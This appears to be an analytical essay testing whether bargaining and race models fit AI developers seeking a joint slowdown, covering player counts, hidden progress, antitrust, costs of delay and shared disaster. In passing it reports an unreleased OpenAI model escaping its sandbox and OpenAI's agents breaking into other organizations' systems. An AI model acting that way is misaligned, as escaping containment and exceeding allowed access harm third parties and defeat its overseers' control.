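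## Which assumptions hold for AI developers

The standard bargaining model has two players who know each other's costs, can sign a binding deal, and are unsure only whether the other is committed. The race models drop some of these assumptions and add others, such as the possibility of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. A few of these assumptions fit AI developers well, but several clearly do not.

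### Two players

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, five American companies that build leading models, signed the September accord with Trump. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and sometimes by only four. A slowdown of more than a few months would therefore have to include Chinese developers. It might also have to include companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

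Some models reduce the game to two players by treating each country as a single player. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that governments guide their companies' choices. This describes the United States in 2026 poorly, because a company and its government may be committed to different things. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), Trump resisted a slowdown that the heads of several American companies had called for, and Anthropic listed its conflict with his administration among the risks to investors.

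Having more developers makes a joint slowdown more fragile. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of being a tough type, the chance that at least one is tough is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 52% with seven.

More competitors may also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety level it chooses, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In one case, losing to another team is half as bad as a disaster, and capability matters much more than cutting corners (e = 0.5 and μ = 6 in the paper's notation). If every team in this case knows the others' capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 19%.

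If each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters a great deal. At μ = 1, where it matters less, five teams are more dangerous than two even when capabilities are private (72% against 56%). AI developers can study each other's released models, so the case in which teams know each other's capabilities is probably closer to reality.

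Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts it towards speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

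Giving each firm in this race more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but if there are few enough firms, it can also lower the chance of catastrophe because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

A slowdown may need the consent of seven or more bargainers, so the assumption of two players fails. Abreu and Gul's proof that bargaining has only one outcome does not apply, because it covers only two bargainers.

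### One actor with a lasting type

A developer's commitments last only as long as the people who control it keep to them. Goel (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders planned to keep just over half of the shareholder votes after the company's listing. Outside investors could not outvote them, which should make the company's course steadier than most listed companies'. But the founders can still change their minds. In February 2026, under their leadership, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in September it called for a slower pace.

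Staff can put pressure on leaders too. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, notes that the chief executives' calls for slower progress followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had given a dire warning about AI. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused the calls.

Even occasional changes of course can destroy the value of a reputation. In the earlier example, player 1 demands 0.6, player 2 demands 0.7, and both discount at 10% a year. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 is committed today, but player 1's leaders may be replaced by new ones who would accept player 2's demand. If this happens at a rate of q a year, player 2 can take 0.4 now or wait for 0.7, which is worth

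0.7q/(q + 0.1)

Waiting is better for player 2 if q is above 0.133, or about one change every seven and a half years. Player 2 then never concedes, and player 1 gains nothing by being believed.

The assumption that each developer is a single actor holds in part. A founder-controlled company is nearly a single actor over a few months, but no company is over the decades that some of the wars of attrition could last. So the claim that a rival must eventually concede to a committed player is reliable only for short contests.

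### Doubt about commitment alone

Developers are also unsure how capable their rivals are, and this can affect safety directly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. If k1 and k2 are their capabilities minus their safety levels, state 1 wins with probability

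e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the limit of a perfectly decisive race with published capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, which measures how much each state minds losing. If η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 20% when the gap is 0.72 and 90% when it is 0.09.

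Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publication makes things worse only when the race is highly decisive, which in their main example is when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. They also find that states are safest when they do not know even their own capability, but developers cannot choose not to know theirs.

The historical cases show the two effects but don't test the theory, because four cases, one for each combination of secrecy and gap, are too few to rule out other explanations. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States prioritized its delayed satellite program and launched a satellite four months later. At about the same time, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles without showing the missiles. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built up its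 own force. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with 40 of its own.

Because the leading American developers are close together, telling them exactly where they stand could lead them to cut corners if the next generation of models is likely to decide the race. Publishing their positions is more likely to help if many more generations are still to come. In either case, rivals could more easily interpret a developer's refusal to slow down if they could rule out a hidden lead.

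The assumption that commitment is the only unknown does not hold for AI developers. Rivals may learn about a developer's capability as well as its commitment from a refusal, so Abreu and Gul's formula for how fast a reputation grows does not hold either.

### Conduct that rivals can see

Rivals can see a new model when its developer releases it, but they can't easily see models still in training or internal use. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the longer such progress stays hidden, the harder it is for firms to sustain a safe pace.

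To shorten the delay, embedded evaluators would need to see the pace of internal work and publish what they find quickly. METR comes fairly close to this at Anthropic, but OpenAI's assessors have narrower access, and Apollo's team has four months for its work. If rivals learned of a change of pace only after four months, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could sustain a safe pace in the earlier example at a hazard of 0.15 a year, but not at 0.13.

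Developers also control much of what evaluators see. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told DT Next that independent auditing will remain a voluntary, company-controlled step until commitments are solid and public.

Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress assumes that a model becomes dangerous only once the firm deploys it. An unreleased OpenAI model contradicted this in 2026 when it escaped its sandbox. A developer that raced in secret might therefore face danger before it earned anything from the new model. That would make cheating less tempting, but its rivals would face the same danger without knowing it.

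The observability assumption therefore holds partly. Rivals can easily check a promise to delay a release, and they can respond to a release within days. Results that depend on a quick response to a change in training are less reliable, including the equilibria in which one firm stops first and expects the other to follow. A reputation for restraint in training would also fade over time, as Cripps and colleagues showed for conduct that others see only through noisy signals.

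### Binding agreements

US antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. Amodei wants the government to give leading developers waivers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver. He also warns that an agreement among a few powerful developers in one country could concentrate power further. According to DT Next, Altman does not think OpenAI has to wait for a waiver before addressing safety.

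A waiver would allow the companies to make a deal but would not force them to keep it. Forcing them would take a law, or a contract that courts were willing to enforce. The Trump administration prefers light regulation and wants to stay ahead of China. The accord it signed with the companies is voluntary.

Agreement between governments would be harder still. Amodei describes four levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

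- A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- Testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
- A speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.
- A substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or a full pause.

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country with a deterrent. The comparison shows that rivals can limit a contest without ending it, but missiles are much easier to count than improvements in a training method. Inputs may be easier to monitor. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could limit data centers' access to electricity and water, or hold companies responsible for the risks they create, but she considers the necessary international coordination highly unrealistic at present.

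Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a binding slowdown. Their dismissive remarks may be just opening positions, but no enforceable agreement currently exists.

The assumption does not hold for now, so Abreu and Pearce's result on Nash bargaining with threats does not apply. Neither does Myerson's result, which requires a concession to be final. Developers can rely only on deals that each side would want to keep anyway, such as the safe pace that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain by threatening to race.

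### Known and stable costs of delay

In the models, each player has a fixed discount rate that everyone knows. Anthropic's recent finances show how quickly the amount a developer loses by waiting can change. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but by the end of the month the price was above $106. Anthropic also reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier.

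A long pause could leave Anthropic paying for chips it wasn't using. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026) puts the company's committed spending on computing and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, which averages about $2 billion a week. Goel reports that Anthropic warned investors it would have to make many of these payments even if demand fell short.

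Rivals now know more about Anthropic's costs than Anthropic knows about OpenAI's, because OpenAI has postponed its own share offering. In the model by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, a player can get better terms through this kind of one-sided uncertainty, so a developer could gain by keeping its finances private.

Leads in capability don't last long either. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, for about a year after its release in March 2023. When Epoch AI compared later models, none had held the top place for much more than three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between models from the same developer.

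Seven weeks is only a week longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, which suggests that Anthropic could lose a lead by delaying. The top model might change seven times during a year of talks. A freeze at current capabilities favors whoever is ahead, so a developer that accepted one in March might reject it in May even if its type hadn't changed. It might also stall, hoping that its next model would improve its position, as the bargainers do in Fanning's model of waiting for news.

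The assumption that costs are known and stable does not hold for AI developers. Without it, they have no fixed r2/(r1 + r2) to agree on, and there is no good reason to expect them to agree at once.

### Rare commitment and shared beliefs about it

Nobody has measured how many developers are committed. The record of 2025 and 2026 is consistent with none being committed, so it is reasonable to assume for now that commitment is rare among companies. There is even less evidence about governments. If commitment were common, the prediction that bargaining wastes almost nothing would fail.

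The assumption of shared beliefs is harder to defend. In the standard model, both sides know the priors, and each knows that the other knows them. But observers such as Sacks and Mowshowitz disagree widely about what kind of company Anthropic is.

Misjudging one's own reputation can lead to a long dispute. Suppose two equally patient developers each demand 0.7 and each has a reputation of 5%, but each wrongly believes that its rival puts its reputation at 20%. Each then thinks it is the stronger side and expects the other to concede at once with probability 1 − 0.05/0.2, or 75%. As a result, neither concedes at the start, and neither understands why the other is holding out.

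This assumption fails, so the prediction that the weaker side gives in early fails too. Wolitzky's guarantee of 1/(1 − ln z) is more robust because it allows the opponent to have mistaken beliefs. The player must still know its own probability of becoming committed, and the opponent must believe that probability is at least as high.

### A divisible gain

Developers bargaining over a slowdown can divide its benefits only if there is some way to compensate the one that gives up more. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat a race for a powerful technology as bargaining over shares of a pie. The winner might suddenly become much more powerful than its rival, and such power is hard to share.

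Companies have more options than states, since they can pay each other, trade computing power or hold each other's shares. For example, Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside its share offering, according to dpa-AFX. A rival that owns part of Anthropic loses a little less if Anthropic wins. The whole purchase was under 2% of the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, so it changes the contest only slightly. But it shows that a developer can sell part of its future gains to a competitor.

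The gain is therefore partly divisible, more so between companies than between governments. Where it can't be divided, the formulas for exact shares are of no use. The parties may then have to choose between a few lopsided deals, the situation in which Abreu and Gul's model predicts the most waste.

### A disaster that hits all alike

If advanced AI killed everyone, every developer would suffer the same loss. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies to the United States and China the argument that a shared loss does not deter racing. Both countries acknowledge the danger but are speeding up their investment, whereas standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty would make them wait.

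Smaller disasters, by contrast, can have worse consequences for the developer that caused them than for its rivals. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, OpenAI faced most of the legal and political consequences, and it stopped training. Its rivals did not face the same consequences. If companies were held responsible for the risks they create, as Wachter suggests, each would bear more of the danger itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would also be easier to sustain if firms took into account the harm to everyone else.

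In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger comes only from the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, because both sides may run dangerous tests. A state's own caution then protects it less, since part of the danger comes from its rival. In the version where nobody knows anyone's capability, with η at 0.9, both sides choose a safety level 45% lower when the winner's and loser's safety matter equally than when only the winner's does. The exception is a race so mild that both sides would otherwise be close to fully safe.

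The assumption holds only for the worst disasters, so Tan's conclusion that danger does not deter racing applies much better to extinction than to a serious security breach.

### Do the models mislead?

One argument that these models do more harm than good is that what a model leaves out can determine its conclusion. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", but in its basic version exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and each country can choose only between normal and accelerated development, not whether to build it at all. They admit that the model does not capture the full complexity of the race, but still conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate.

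The question of which game AI developers are playing also matters outside economics. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that stopping is pointless because someone else would build AGI anyway. Readers can enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, the answer depends on how great the danger is.

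The models also have conflicting implications for caution. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer known to hold back whatever happens invites its rivals to race ahead. By contrast, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too and all of them may be better off. A developer could easily choose whichever model supports what it already wants to do.

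The two models differ on whether a rival's best response to restraint is more restraint, and developers' behavior can provide evidence about that. Anthropic's delay is a first test. Google showed no sign of waiting, which slightly favors the pessimistic model, but one rival's behavior over a few weeks is very little evidence.

The bargaining models are unreliable forecasts of who would get which terms, because each formula needs several doubtful assumptions to hold at once. Simpler parts of the theory are more robust. Bayes' rule applies to inferences from a developer's conduct however many rivals it has, and whether or not anyone can enforce a deal. The argument that a developer achieves little by stopping alone if its rival will never stop requires only that the rival's work keeps the danger just as high. The models are more useful for deciding what to check next than for predicting a deal.

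| Assumption | Verdict | Result that falls without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Fails | A single predictable outcome of bargaining |
| One actor with a lasting type | Holds in part, over months | A rival eventually concedes to a committed player |
| Doubt about commitment alone | Fails | The formula for how fast a reputation grows |
| Conduct that rivals can see | Holds in part, for releases | One firm stops and the other quickly follows |
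| Binding agreements | Fails | One concession ends the dispute; Nash bargaining with threats |
| Known and stable costs of delay | Fails | The Rubinstein split and immediate agreement |
| Rare commitment | Holds for companies, on thin evidence | Bargaining wastes almost nothing |
| Shared beliefs about commitment | Fails | The weaker side gives in early |
| A divisible gain | Holds in part, between companies | Exact shares for each side |
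| A disaster that hits all alike | Holds in part, for the worst disasters | Danger does not deter racing |
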